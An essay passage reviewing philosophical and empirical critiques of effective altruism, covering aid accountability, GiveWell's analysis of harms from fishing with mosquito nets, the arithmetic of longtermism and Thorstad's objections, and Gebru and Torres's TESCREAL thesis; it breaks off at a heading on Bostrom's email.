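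Brian Berkey replied to the institutional critics in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2018). He argues that nothing in effective altruism favours bed nets over political reform. If a campaign for better labour laws would do more good than nets, effective altruists should fund the campaign. Critics who think the campaign would do more good therefore disagree with effective altruists about facts, while those who want money to go to reform even when it would do less good have to explain this to the people who would lose out.

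Berkey's argument works as a defence of the principle. Whether effective altruists apply it fairly depends on what they fund, and they have funded a good deal of political work. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, spent roughly $200 million on criminal justice reform in the United States before it made the programme independent in 2021. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which effective altruists founded in 2020, tests paint for lead and presses governments to enforce limits. Other effective altruists pay for campaigns to stop food companies buying eggs from caged hens.

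Effective altruists therefore don't ignore institutions, but their funding still leans heavily towards health programmes. When Coefficient Giving gave up its criminal justice work, it said that GiveWell's charities looked like a better use of large sums. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a one-off increase from $175 million. The $1 billion for that year is about five times what Coefficient Giving spent on criminal justice over several years.

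This may be the right decision, because political campaigns often fail and it is hard to tell whether a law would have passed without them. But a donor who insists on trials will miss the occasional campaign that achieves a great deal. Effective altruists know this, and they accept long odds and weak evidence when the subject is AI. They would have a better answer to Srinivasan if they took equally speculative bets on trade rules or corruption, or could show that they had looked and found nothing worth funding.

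### Harm and accountability

Larry Temkin, a philosopher who had long argued for giving to aid charities, became much more doubtful in *Being Good in a World of Need* (2022). He worries that aid can prop up bad governments and draw skilled people from public service into better-paying foreign agencies. He also takes up the economist Angus Deaton's argument that a government funded by taxes needs its citizens' consent, while one funded by foreign money mainly has to please donors. Temkin still thinks that rich people should help, but he doubts that rescuing a child from a pond is a good model for aid, because such a rescue doesn't weaken local institutions as aid can.

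Trials can't do much to settle whether aid weakens governments. They usually compare places under the same government, so if free bed nets led a health ministry to do less, villages with and without nets would both suffer, and the comparison would not reveal the harm. Critics also can't point to a good estimate of the damage, and healthier children may benefit a country's institutions.

The Congolese grant illustrates the worry. GiveWell will pay for roughly two thirds of the country's net campaigns in this cycle, and it admits that other funders may cut back as a result. It also fears that the increase from 21 campaigns in the previous cycle to 31 could overburden the national malaria programme. GiveWell consulted the programme and will fund five of the campaigns only if the programme and its partners agree. But these are officials and aid agencies, and a Congolese mother who disagrees with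 GiveWell's choice cannot vote it out. She can leave the net unused, but few seem to, since GiveWell estimates that 87 per cent of children under five sleep under a net after a campaign. This suggests that people want the nets, but it doesn't show whether they would have preferred a clinic.

Singer's postscript is awkward for anyone who thinks donors can do without such checks. He saw a serious case for refusing aid to countries that took no steps to slow their population growth, if analysis showed that famine was otherwise unavoidable. He denied that this would be coercion, because he thought donors have no duty to give where aid won't work, but the people who would go hungry had no part in the decision.

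Leif Wenar brought these worries to a wider audience in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (2024), a Wired article. He accepts that aid can do good and compares it to a drug with known side effects. He objects that GiveWell advertises the lives it saves but not the deaths it may have caused, such as when bandits kill people for a charity's cash. He also wants donors to give more power to the people they affect and to be accountable to them.

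GiveWell answered that its research does account for side effects and that Wenar could have found most of his facts on its website. GiveWell (2017), on a page it updated in 2025, describes percentage adjustments for effects such as drug resistance, though it admits its estimates do not cover every cost and benefit. *On Leif Wenar's Absurdly Unconvincing Critique Of Effective Altruism* adds that even if every claim in Wenar's article were true, the article would show only that some charities have flaws.

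The replies also complain that Wenar is one-sided. He asks donors to imagine telling a loved one that they would make the same decision even if the loved one were among the people it might hurt. A commenter on Wenar's *Open Letter to Young EAs* objects that such tests leave out the harm of doing nothing. A fair version would also ask donors to imagine telling a loved one that they won't get a bed net because it might harm someone else.

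### How much harm would it take?

Wenar gives the example of people fishing with mosquito nets. The fine mesh catches young fish, so a campaign against malaria might leave a lakeside village with less to eat. GiveWell wrote *Analysis of Harms from Fishing with Insecticide-Treated Nets* (2025) partly in response to criticism. The analysis lets readers work out how large the harm would have to be to change a donor's choice.

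A campaign might provide mosquito nets for a million people, of whom 165,000 are under five. Without nets, 0.54 per cent of these children, or 891, would die of malaria each year. Nets prevent 45 per cent of such deaths and give each child 1.1 years of effective cover, so the campaign prevents 441 deaths. GiveWell doubles this to allow for other benefits, giving the equivalent of 882 child deaths prevented. It also guesses that fishing with the nets reduces fish stocks by about 2 per cent for five years, and that roughly one more child dies of malnutrition as a result. Allowing for lost income, pollution and harm to older people raises the estimated harm to the equivalent of two child deaths.

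Suppose this campaign scores 10 against GiveWell's benchmark before counting any harm from the fishing. An obvious alternative is GiveDirectly, a charity that gives poor people cash to spend as they choose. GiveWell now scores GiveDirectly's main programme at 3 to 4. If the campaign's cost stays the same, its score falls in proportion to the harm.

| Result for the net campaign | Score | Benefit lost | Harm per million people, in child deaths |
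|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to GiveWell's funding bar | 6 | 40% | 353 |
| Does no more good than GiveDirectly's cash | 3 to 4 | 60–70% | 529–617 |
| Does no good on balance | 0 | 100% | 882 |

The harm would therefore have to be more than 250 times GiveWell's best guess before the donor should switch to cash. That guess is uncertain. Rethink Priorities' *Impact of mosquito nets on fisheries*, a review that GiveWell commissioned in April 2024, found no quantitative evidence that nets deplete fisheries and little research on either side. But even if GiveWell's guess were wrong by a factor of 50, nets would still rank above cash. GiveWell's mistake about who would get nets anyway mattered at least 40 times as much as fishing does in an average area.

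A survey on the Tanzanian side of Lake Tanganyika found that over 80 per cent of households had fished with mosquito nets at some point. GiveWell estimates that in a place where everyone does this and people already overfish, the harm is 182 child deaths per million people. It also expects families there to use the nets against malaria for a shorter time, which reduces the benefit from 882 to 529 on the same scale. Together these effects remove about 60 per cent of a net distribution campaign's value and lower its score to 4, about level with giving cash. GiveWell thinks the true effect could range from a small loss of value to more harm than good.

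GiveWell believes that such places make up less than 1 per cent of the areas where it funds nets, but it does not know how to identify them in advance. Wenar's point is a good reason to survey fishing villages before a campaign, and perhaps to offer some of them something else, such as indoor spraying, but it does not justify ending net distribution in the rest of the country.

The calculation also does not weaken his demand for accountability. A family that loses its catch gains nothing from the survival of a child in the hills. Governments make similar trade-offs when they build dams, but citizens can vote against a government or take it to court. Donors could at least consult fishing villages first and compensate them for losses, which would cost little compared with $276 million.

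### Where the money comes from

Crary argued in *The Toxic Ideology of Longtermism* (2023) that the very rich find longtermism attractive because it leaves the economic system alone. *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, a collection that Carol Adams, Crary and Lori Gruen edited in the same year, makes a related complaint about effective altruist funding. Many of its contributors work in animal advocacy, and they argue that this money steers the field towards groups that can report countable victories and away from sanctuaries and community organising.

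Even effective altruism's least controversial work relies heavily on rich donors. Of the $276 million for Congolese nets, about $212 million came from Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from one couple. People in a movement with so few large donors have an obvious reason not to ask whether anyone should be that rich, even if the donors never mention the subject.

The usual reply is that a net stops mosquitoes no matter who paid for it. That is a good reason to accept the money, and a critic who thinks Moskovitz should pay far higher taxes can agree that he should buy nets in the meantime. But the reply does not answer the charge that the movement avoids certain questions. Singer did not avoid them in 1972, when he wrote that even his weaker principle would slow the consumer society and perhaps end it, and that there were several reasons to welcome this. Effective altruists who advise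 people to earn a fortune and give it away now hold a very different view.

The complaint from animal advocates is partly about facts. If a sanctuary changes how thousands of visitors think about animals, it may do more good than a pledge from an egg buyer, and researchers could try to test this. Some contributors would reject that test because they think the sanctuary owes care to the animals it has taken in, whichever does more good.

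### Loyalty and integrity

In *Doing Good Better* (2015), which Srinivasan reviewed, MacAskill recalls visiting a hospital in Ethiopia that treats women with fistula, a severe childbirth injury. He had hugged some of the patients and wanted to donate, but decided against it, since he would have been favouring these women over others merely because he had met them. Many readers admire this decision, though others find it cold.

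Singer defends the same impartiality in his postscript. He allows that it may normally be best for people to take care of their own lives first, but only because this arrangement tends to work well for everyone, and he thinks extreme hunger overrides it. Critics answer that a mother who feeds her daughter because that is the most efficient system misunderstands what it is to be a mother.

The philosopher Bernard Williams raised a related objection to utilitarianism in 1973. He imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and push the work further. Under utilitarianism, George should accept, and Williams thought this treats a man's deepest commitments as one more item in a sum. Early advocates of earning to give reasoned much like the utilitarian in this case when they said that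 if an altruist turned down a job in finance, someone less generous would fill it.

Effective altruists today mostly reply that they are not utilitarians. The careers charity 80,000 Hours advises against seriously harmful jobs in almost all cases, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm. Someone who gives away 10 per cent of her income can spend the other 90 per cent on her family, her friends and the fistula hospital. This reply answers most of the objection, but only by abandoning Singer's conclusion. If Singer's pond example shows what people owe to strangers, 10 per cent is nowhere near enough. Otherwise, effective altruism is a method for spending whatever people choose to give, and how much they should give needs a separate argument.

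Even then, some critics will not accept that the 10 per cent should go wherever it does the most good. They can rightly point out that people choose sensibly between friendship, work and art without a common unit of value. But a donor who funds the hospital still leaves someone else without a net, whether or not she compares the two. Close comparisons should not trouble her much, because GiveWell says it uses its models mainly to find large differences. If the nets would do twenty times as much good, she needs a reason why having met the patients should outweigh the good her money could have done for everyone else.

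## Objections to the moral argument for longtermism

A donor who gives where money does the most good has no obvious reason to count only people alive today, and counting future people can make bed nets a much lower priority. MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, wrote the fullest defence of strong longtermism, *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021). They point out that recorded history covers about 5,000 years, while Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

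### The argument and its arithmetic

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers in 1984 to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the greater difference between peace and the smaller war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would end a civilisation that had barely begun.

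Greaves and MacAskill quantify this idea, and Thornley's *Summary* of their paper sets out the steps. If humanity has only a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting the ten million centuries until Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion lives per century, the expected number of future lives is 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion. Once they allow for space settlement and conscious computer minds, Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. They then estimate that spending $250 billion on stronger health systems would lower the chance of extinction in the next hundred years by 1 in 2.2 million. That is about 200 million extra lives for every $100, compared with 0.025 for the best charities that help people now.

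Nearly all of that gap comes from counting future lives in space and conscious machines. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the same $100 saves about 0.018 lives, slightly fewer than a good global health charity does. Someone who doubts that humans will settle space or create conscious machines could therefore accept the other figures and still fund bed nets, unless she thinks the chance of humanity lasting a billion years on Earth is much higher than 0.1 per cent.

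Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) contains the most famous version of the arithmetic, which leaves out space settlement and computer minds. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, there will be 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) is therefore worth 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. Bostrom assumes that lives usually have positive value, that their values add up, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists.

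### People who never exist

Many philosophers reject the last of these assumptions. In *The New Moral Mathematics* (2022), a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, Kieran Setiya stressed how much the case for longtermism depends on denying that creating a happy person is morally neutral. A couple who decide not to have a child do not wrong anyone, because the child never exists to complain. If the same is true of humanity as a whole, extinction would be a catastrophe for the eight billion people it killed, but the loss would be no greater because 10¹⁶ future people never came to exist. Greaves and MacAskill's health programme would then count as saving about 3,600 present lives by reducing the risk of extinction, at almost $70 million each, though it would also prevent smaller pandemics.

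MacAskill's book includes an argument against neutrality that goes back to the philosopher John Broome. In it, a woman who conceives now will have a child with migraines, but if she waits a few months she will have a different child without them. Both children would have good lives. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, then the two options are equally good, yet it seems clearly better to wait. A defender of neutrality can answer that having no child is too different from having either child for the options to be ranked. But this answer makes many other things hard to rank. If a policy made everyone alive a little worse off and also added some happy people, the defender might be unable to call it worse.

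Greaves and MacAskill reply differently, arguing that longtermists can also improve the future. If people build a superintelligent AI with good values, fewer future people may lead terrible lives, and almost everyone agrees that this matters. This reply preserves a case for longtermism, but it replaces the fairly clear aim of survival with a much vaguer one. Knowing whether a grant will make life better in ten thousand years is even harder than knowing whether it makes extinction less likely.

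### Can anyone foresee the effects?

Philosophers call this difficulty cluelessness. A driver might run over the future founder of a world government or the founder's chief opponent, but the two are equally likely, so she can ignore both possibilities. Greaves distinguishes such cases from ones where there are real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. For example, saving children from malaria may help a country grow richer, and may also change its population and politics in ways that matter more in the long run.

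Longtermists answer that extinction is an exception because it is permanent. They only need to show that a future with people is better than one without, which doesn't require predicting what people will do in a million years. Donors who are unsure how to prevent extinction can fund research or save their money for later.

Work meant to reduce a risk can increase it. Ord opposes research into deflecting asteroids, because anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. It is also uncertain whether humanity's survival would be good overall. Heather Browning and Walter Veit raise this problem in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), an Oxford volume by supporters and critics. In the *Summary thread*, where contributors describe their chapters, they argue that animals already vastly outnumber humans and that many suffer a great deal. They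 want longtermists to promote lasting respect for animals. But if they are right about the numbers, a longtermist cannot be confident that survival is good until she has some idea how future people will treat animals.

Because bed nets also have unforeseeable effects, cluelessness favours them over work on extinction only if donors may set aside effects they can't estimate. Most people do this all the time, but a longtermist has to explain why it would be reasonable when the effects she sets aside may be the largest.

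### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Bostrom also considers a future with 10⁵² lives, most of them in computers. He writes that if there is even a 1 per cent chance that this figure is right, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. No experiment could detect such a small effect, so a fundraiser could claim that almost any project achieves it.

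Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting tiny chances of vast value override everything else. Bostrom himself mocked this in a 2009 dialogue, *Pascal's Mugging*. In it, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

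Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most serious objections to their view, but they reply that rejecting it also creates problems. Suppose someone can save a million people for certain, or trade that for a 99 per cent chance of saving a billion. Most people would trade. Now suppose she can keep trading, each time multiplying the number of lives by a thousand and the probability by 0.99. After a thousand trades, her chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 23,000. If she thinks that final gamble is worse than saving a million people for certain, she must refuse one of the trades, or else believe that every trade is an improvement but the end result is worse than the start. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that this dilemma is very hard to avoid.

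They also reply that the probabilities are not so small. Their example is $1 billion spent on AI safety for a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which a government might well think worthwhile. An individual's chance is far smaller. They estimate that a $1,000 donation to health systems has about a 1 in 550 trillion chance of preventing extinction. This may be one reason to agree with Barrett and Schmidt (*Longtermist political philosophy*, 2022) that the case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individuals.

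Emma Curran's chapter in the Oxford volume raises a different problem with small chances. Some philosophers think people should compare individuals' claims one by one and not add up many weak claims to defeat a strong one. In GiveWell's Nigerian example, malaria medicine lowers each child's risk of dying by about 1 in 380. A donation to prevent extinction gives no single future person a benefit close to that. This argument persuades only those who already object to adding up claims, but many people do object when adding them up would mean leaving a child to die.

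### Thorstad's result

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and one of the volume's editors, accepts longtermists' ethical assumptions but disputes their calculations. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he accepts that the values of all lives can be added together and that expected value is a guide to decisions. He then asks how much reducing extinction risk is worth if the risk is as high as many longtermists believe. Ord, for example, puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

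Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth *v*, and that every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Let *V* be the expected value of the whole future. With probability 1 − *r*, humanity survives this century, gains *v* and then faces a future worth *V* again. So:

*V* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *V*), which gives *V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the future is worth 0.8*v*/0.2 = 4*v*, only four times as much as a single century.

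Suppose people can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* but can't change the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* + *V*, which equals *v*/*r*, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, whatever *r* is. If *r* is 20 per cent and *f* is 10 per cent, this century's risk falls to 18 per cent and the value of the future rises from 4*v* to 0.82 × 5*v* = 4.1*v*. If *r* is 2 per cent, the value rises from 49*v* to 49.1*v*. When the risk is high, there is more of it to remove, but humanity will probably not last as long afterwards, and the two effects cancel out.

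Believing that there is a high risk of extinction therefore does not strengthen the case for preventing extinction, and it weakens the case if people compare equal cuts in percentage points. Cutting the risk by one point is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5*v* when it is 2 per cent.

Bostrom's example, which assumes a billion lives per century, shows how much this matters. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 10⁻⁸ × 5 billion = 50 lives, rather than a hundred million.

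But *v* is still very large. With ten billion people alive, a century contains 10¹² years of life, so a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 100 billion years. Thorstad estimates that good global health charities provide a year of life for about $100. At that price, the cut would be worth up to $10 trillion. Extinction therefore remains a serious problem under his result, and he accepts that some work on it may be very valuable. But longtermists can no longer claim that any reduction in the risk, however small, outweighs everything else, so they have to show how much their projects reduce it.

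Thorstad also considers assumptions more favourable to longtermism. If people could cut the risk by 10 per cent in every century, the gain would be 0.56*v* when the risk starts at 20 per cent. If the value of each century grew with the square of the time elapsed, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk would be worth 4.5*v* at a risk of 20 per cent, but almost 50,000*v* at 0.2 per cent. Reducing risk therefore has very large value only if humanity is fairly safe for most of its future.

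### The time of perils

Longtermists can avoid this objection if existential risk is high now but will soon fall permanently. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period the "time of perils", when a civilisation can destroy itself but has not yet learned how to prevent this.

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16*v*, almost all of it from the better chance of reaching the safe period. The value falls to 2.8*v* if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries and to 0.1*v* if it lasts fifty. Humanity would probably not survive fifty such centuries, so helping it through the first achieves little. This defence therefore works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low.

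Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad objects that they say little about how this would happen or how much it would reduce existential risk. He takes world unity as an example. A country with 5 per cent of the world's people already has reason to protect them, so a united world would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. He thinks longtermists need a much larger change.

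Others hope that living on several planets will keep people safe. This would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 this century. The larger dangers are engineered diseases and hostile AI, and people on Mars might not escape those.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they should devote more of their work to safety. In his economic model, existential risk may rise for some time and then fall towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but objects that Aschenbrenner makes consumption the source of the risk, while longtermists mostly fear new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country has an incentive to leave the cost to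 others.

Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most to people who fear AI, that a superintelligent machine with good aims could protect humanity from every other danger. Anyone who thinks a machine could kill everyone has some reason to think a friendly one could keep everyone safe. But the machine would have to stay powerful and trustworthy for thousands of years, and nobody can be confident that it would. Thorstad also doubts the case for fearing AI, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026).

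Longtermists don't need to be confident that extinction risk will fall, though. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the risk will fall to one in a million per century after two dangerous centuries. If it does, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth about 16,000*v*, so this possibility alone adds 160*v* to the expected value of the cut. To dismiss that, someone would have to ignore 1 per cent chances, and few people would ignore a 1 per cent chance of a plane crash.

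 Thorstad's result therefore leaves longtermists with a narrower case, which rests on a modest credence in one particular story about the future.

### Other errors in the moral mathematics

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that longtermists make further errors, such as confusing the risk in a single century with the total risk over all centuries. Bostrom reaches his figure of a hundred million lives by assuming that a small cut in risk gives humanity a small chance of surviving the full billion years. But even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving those ten million centuries requires the risk per century to be below about two in a million. That is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than 20 per cent, and no generation can hold all later ones to that level.

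Another error is to ignore other dangers. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 what it would cost to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its level, with a $250 billion programme. Under the middle one of their three estimates of that risk, a year of life costs $18 to $50, well below the $100 that Thorstad uses for global health. But people whom the programme saves from a plague may still die in a nuclear war. Thorstad recalculates the cost with all other risks included:

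| What the programme reduces | Cost per year of life if total risk is 20% a century | If total risk is 1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Biological risk in every century | $7,100–20,000 | $18–50 |
| Biological risk in this century only | $35,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |

Thorstad's last objection is that longtermists count the people the world could hold rather than the number it is likely to hold. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. But fertility could recover, and a projection over many centuries is highly speculative. Their projection is a reason to widen the range of estimates, but hardly to replace 10¹⁶ with 30 billion.

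In the Oxford volume, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden find that standard population models do not guarantee a recovery after a disaster, especially one that destroys buildings, machines and natural resources along with people. Parfit had assumed that the survivors of a terrible war would rebuild. If their numbers never recovered, a disaster that killed 10 per cent of people would also reduce the number of future lives by about 10 per cent, and preventing it would be worth about a tenth as much as preventing extinction. Since smaller disasters are often more likely, they might deserve more attention. This weakens the case for giving special priority to preventing extinction, but it gives longtermists a new reason to care about ordinary wars and famines.

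### Atrocity and surveillance

Torres argued in *Against Longtermism* (2021) that the view is dangerous as well as mistaken. Torres fears that people who believe in an immensely valuable future will excuse terrible acts to reach it, as some earlier utopians did. By Bostrom's arithmetic, for example, if reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives, a government that killed a million innocent people to achieve it would do a hundred times as much good as harm.

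Torres's main evidence is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares inventions to balls that people draw from an urn and cannot put back. Most have been good or mixed, but someone may draw a black ball, an invention that destroys the civilisation that makes it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a nuclear bomb from common materials. He hypothesises that technology will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world gets much better at preventive policing and global government. To show what such policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that computers monitor for signs of a plot.

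Bostrom does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true, and he warns that such powers could serve a tyrant. But he says the hypothesis gives people a considerable reason to want those powers, so Torres is right to treat the paper as more than a thought experiment. It is less clear that longtermism is to blame. Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as devastation, and someone who cares only about people alive today would also accept a good deal of surveillance to prevent that. A longtermist might want less evidence first, because with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, even a slight chance that the hypothesis is true might seem enough.

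Longtermists reply that good ends do not justify every means. Greaves and MacAskill say people ought to do what is best for the far future only when this requires fairly little sacrifice and violates no serious moral constraint. Bostrom says his rule of minimising existential risk is "not a principle of absolute validity". These limits rule out the massacre. However, many philosophers who believe in rights also think it is permissible to violate them when enough is at stake, for example if torturing one person would save a city. If 10¹⁶ lives count in full, the stakes are nearly always high enough. Longtermists must therefore treat some constraints as absolute, or deny that distant and unlikely benefits can override them.

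MacAskill and Ord also appeal to moral uncertainty. They argue that since nobody knows which moral theory is right, people should avoid acts that common sense strongly condemns. This argument fails if people handle the uncertainty by maximising expected value. Someone who gives a 1 per cent chance to a theory that counts all 10¹⁶ lives, and multiplies the stakes by that probability, will still do what the theory recommends. She needs a rule that stops one theory from overriding the others just because it assigns larger stakes.

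The practical case against atrocity is stronger. A government that kills a million people has no good evidence that it is making extinction less likely, and may well start a war that makes it more likely. Thorstad's correction strengthens this case by reducing the gain in Bostrom's example from a hundred million lives to 50. Torres's argument succeeds against anyone who combines Bostrom's figures with unrestricted maximising, but the leading defenders of longtermism reject that combination.

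Their constraints give less protection against lawful policies. On most accounts, a donor who lets a malaria programme close to fund research on the far future violates nobody's rights, and a parliament can vote for mass surveillance. In the Oxford volume, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that democratic governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which mostly counts benefits to their present citizens, to decide how much to spend on preventing catastrophes. They think this analysis would already justify spending far more than governments do now. A government that took their advice could prepare for pandemics without asking voters to make sacrifices for 10¹⁶ people who may never live.

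## The TESCREAL thesis: one movement descended from eugenics

Two years after attacking longtermism, Torres joined Timnit Gebru in arguing that it was only the latest part of a single movement. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, they argue that seven overlapping ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. They trace all seven to the eugenics of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

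### The seven parts

The acronym lists the ideologies in roughly the order they appeared, starting with transhumanism. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls the next three mere variations of transhumanism. Extropianism was the libertarian version that Max More and Tom Morrow promoted in a magazine from 1988. They invented the word "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, and hoped that intelligence, order and lifespan could grow without limit. Singularitarians expect technology to reach a point, called the Singularity, when it advances faster than people can understand, perhaps because AI has begun to improve itself. In the version of cosmism he published in 2010, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel looks forward to uploaded minds that spread through space and re-engineer it. Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism complete the list.

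In the same article, Torres defines a "TESCREAList" both as a person who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies and as anyone with links to more than one. A nurse who reads LessWrong and gives a tenth of her pay to buy bed nets meets the second definition, even if she finds the idea of uploaded minds absurd. Torres's claim that TESCREALists want a posthuman civilisation among the stars is plausible under the first definition but false of many people under the second.

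### From eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres begin by tracing the movement to eugenics, which they divide into two waves, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper by Jaiswal (2025). The first wave began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who wanted "fit" people to have more children, while other eugenicists tried to stop the "unfit" from having any. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 until 1979, and Nazi Germany copied its programme. The second wave came in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within a generation. Gebru and Torres connect the two waves through transhumanism, because Julian Huxley promoted both transhumanism and eugenics.

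They then point to shared people and institutions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the Extropians' mailing list and went on to shape the later movements. Yudkowsky also founded the Singularity Institute, an AI research charity that received more than $1.6 million from the investor Peter Thiel. Most of these connections are on the public record, but some are weak. For example, Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the paper, lists a $5.16 million grant to the Center for AI Safety as money for Elon Musk's company xAI because the centre's director advises xAI.

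Gebru and Torres also find that people across the bundle share a hope for a technological paradise, and that many fear a technological apocalypse. People across the bundle also prize intelligence and often measure it by IQ, a habit that Gebru and Torres trace to the first eugenicists. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, attitudes such as racism, classism and ableism "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI".

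Gebru and Torres also argue that the goal of building AGI came from these ideas. Goertzel helped to popularise the term in a 2007 book and wanted to build "transhuman AGI". The founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, approached Thiel for money after a 2010 conference about the Singularity. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views, and Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profits.

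The TESCREAL ideologies explain the start of the race to build AGI better than its later speed. In 2010, AGI was an unfashionable goal and there was no product to sell, so a believer in the Singularity had more reason to fund it than an ordinary investor did. After ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, Microsoft had a commercial reason to invest a reported $10 billion, whether or not it believed in the Singularity.

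Finally, Gebru and Torres blame the pursuit of AGI for present harms. General systems need huge datasets that nobody checks properly. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and abuse for OpenAI. An executive at Lesan AI, which translates Ethiopian languages, said investors had walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made his company obsolete. Yet large models perform poorly in those languages. Gebru and Torres add that companies use talk of extinction to avoid responsibility for such harms.

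The harms are real, but eugenics isn't needed to explain any of them. A company that wants to cut costs will look for cheap labour whatever ideas influenced its founders.

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should stop pursuing AGI and build well-defined systems that people can test. An engineer can test a program that translates Amharic because she knows what it should do and can count its mistakes, but she cannot do this for a system that is supposed to perform any task. In 2022 Meta advertised its model Galactica as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems "and more". Users soon got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days.

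A defender of general systems can reply that people can test them for particular uses and dangers. For example, a hospital can check how well a chatbot writes discharge letters before doctors rely on it. But such tests cover only the uses that someone has thought of, and companies release chatbots for all uses at once. The argument against general systems is serious, and it does not depend on the history of eugenics. Hanna and Bender, two critics of AI hype, cited it on a podcast in December 2025 simply as a logical flaw in the idea of AGI.

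### Huxley and the Extropians

Huxley clearly supported eugenics, even late in life. He became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959, two years after he published his essay on transhumanism. In the essay he called for "quality of people, not mere quantity" and for a policy to slow population growth. In the same passage he called ugly towns immoral and argued for better education for everyone. He had also co-written *We Europeans* (1935), a book against Nazi race theory. He seems to have hoped to improve humanity as a whole, though somebody would still have had to decide which people were of good quality.

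Huxley's influence on the transhumanists who organised three decades later is harder to show. An article from the University of Fribourg argues that More "merely reiterates" Huxley when he writes that people should take charge of their own evolution, and suggests that More may have had strategic reasons for not crediting him. But similar ideas do not prove descent, since anyone who read Darwin and science fiction might have had the same thought. *The Politics of Transhumanism* describes the early Extropians as libertarians who believed in "spontaneous order", the idea that free people coordinate well without a planner, whereas Huxley's society had campaigned in the 1930s for a law on voluntary sterilisation. Bostrom credited Huxley in a 2005 history of transhumanism, so later members knew about him, but the movement may have adopted him as an ancestor only after it had formed.

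The line from the Extropians to later movements is much clearer. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* names More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky among about a hundred people on an early mailing list. It also names Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, whose later career had little to do with these movements. Establishing what the members believed would require reading their messages, since the list shows only who talked to whom.

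### Bostrom's email, IQ and race

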